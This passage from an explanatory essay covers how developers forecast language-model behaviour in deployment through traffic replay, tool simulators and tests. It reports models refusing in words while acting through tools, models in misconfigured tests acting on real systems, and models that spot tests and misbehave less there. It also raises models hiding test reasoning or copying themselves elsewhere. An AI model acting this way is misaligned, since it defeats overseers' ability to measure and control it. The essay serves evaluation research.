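A replay uses past conversations, but a new model may attract different people or give existing users new ideas. Requests involving images and other media spiked when ChatGPT gained a new image generator in April 2025, and their share stayed higher than before. After another image release in April 2026, the share reached 7.8% worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Individual users had also tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first month.

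There is less evidence on price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, finds that price alone explains little about usage and that some groups of users stay with a model through updates. This suggests that a small price cut may not change the mix much. It is weaker evidence that the mix would stay the same if an expensive model became free, because that could bring in people who had never used it.

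The error caused by this obstacle can be modest. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor and from its own release. If the replay software had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast from the older conversations would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Even forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

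These comparisons cover a series of fairly similar chat models, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying them to a sudden change in what a model can do. Old traffic contains hardly any requests for an ability that did not exist, so weighting it does not help. A provider can partly solve this by first releasing the model to a small random group of users and sampling their conversations. This sample will miss uses that take months to develop, so the provider has to repeat the test as traffic changes.

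### In distribution relative to what?

The runway detector's training images were supposed to come from the same distribution as the images it would process in service. A language model has no single distribution shared by training and use. Its developer first trains it to predict text from an enormous corpus, then trains it further on examples of good answers and on graded answers, and then releases it to users whose prompts differ from both sets of training data. A prompt can be common in the corpus and rare among users, or the reverse.

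Even user traffic does not provide a single reference for the domain. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the data of Chatterji and colleagues, but for about a third of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier Anthropic study. *ShareChat* (2025), a data set of conversations with several chatbots, classified 63% of requests to Perplexity, which is built around search, and 34% of requests to ChatGPT as seeking information. Chatterji and colleagues found 24% for ChatGPT by mid-2025. The proportions therefore probably depend on the product and on how researchers collect and classify conversations.

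If a language model's domain is defined by its traffic, generalisation bounds based on training error do not apply, because they require the training data to be a random sample of that traffic, and a corpus of web text is not. Bounds based on testing still apply if the developer keeps a random sample of traffic out of training and tests the model on it.

A provider can therefore replace the claim that an input is "in distribution" with a statement such as "sampled from consumer conversations in these countries between January and June". Keeping the sample out of training takes care. OpenAI replays conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, so these conversations could end up in a later training set.

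### Agents help to write their own inputs

A chatbot's next input comes mainly from the user, whereas an agent that edits files or searches the web gets much of its input from the results of its own actions. Anthropic's June report says that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks of this kind. When people wrote a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session for the same task had one human prompt.

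Changing the model therefore changes the input distribution, even if every user makes the same requests. Suppose a new agent has a 2% chance at each step of doing something the recorded agent did not. After 100 steps, it has a 13% chance of still being on the recorded path. Once the paths separate, the log doesn't contain the results of the new agent's actions. Running the untested agent on live systems to get those results could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

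Williams and colleagues reply with a simulator, in which another language model supplies the result that each tool would have returned. The simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A model then compared real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

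That is a strong result, but the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The team also used only sessions for which it had the full state of the code. Reconstructing what an agent could see in somebody's email or bank account will often be harder.

Chatbot traffic is a poor substitute for such tests, because a model can refuse a request in words while carrying it out through a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports cases of this in all six models studied.

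The tests need their own enforced domain. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models in misconfigured tests had acted on real systems. The declared domain was an isolated test, but nothing enforced the isolation.

### When the model recognises the test

A runway detector processes a test image exactly as it would process the same image in flight. A language model may pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently, which makes the test itself a source of distribution shift. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations that it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $s$ of the test prompts, the measured rate is

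$$r = 0.1\%\times s + 1\%\times(1-s).$$

At $s=99\%$, the measured rate is about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the rate in situations the model treats as real. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asking whether each was a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

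On replayed conversations, all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Replay gives a misbehaviour rate close to the real one because the model suspects a test about as often in both cases, so its misbehaviour rates with and without that suspicion mix in similar proportions. If the invented model above suspected a test in 5.4% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 0.95% of all real conversations. Even if it suspected a test 2.6 times as often during the replay, the measured rate would be 0.87%.

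The comparison used conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A forecast for a new model uses conversations begun by its predecessor, and a capable model might notice that it did not write the earlier answers. A provider can check for this by measuring how often each new model recognizes tests, although explicit reasoning about tests will be a less useful sign if models learn to leave it out.

Replay also cannot supply situations that ordinary users never create, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another computer. Developers have to construct those situations, which are the easiest for the model to recognise as tests. Developers can make the details more realistic and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it becomes less likely to classify the situation as a test. If it does, the rate of a behaviour in the obvious tests does not reliably predict its rate in service.
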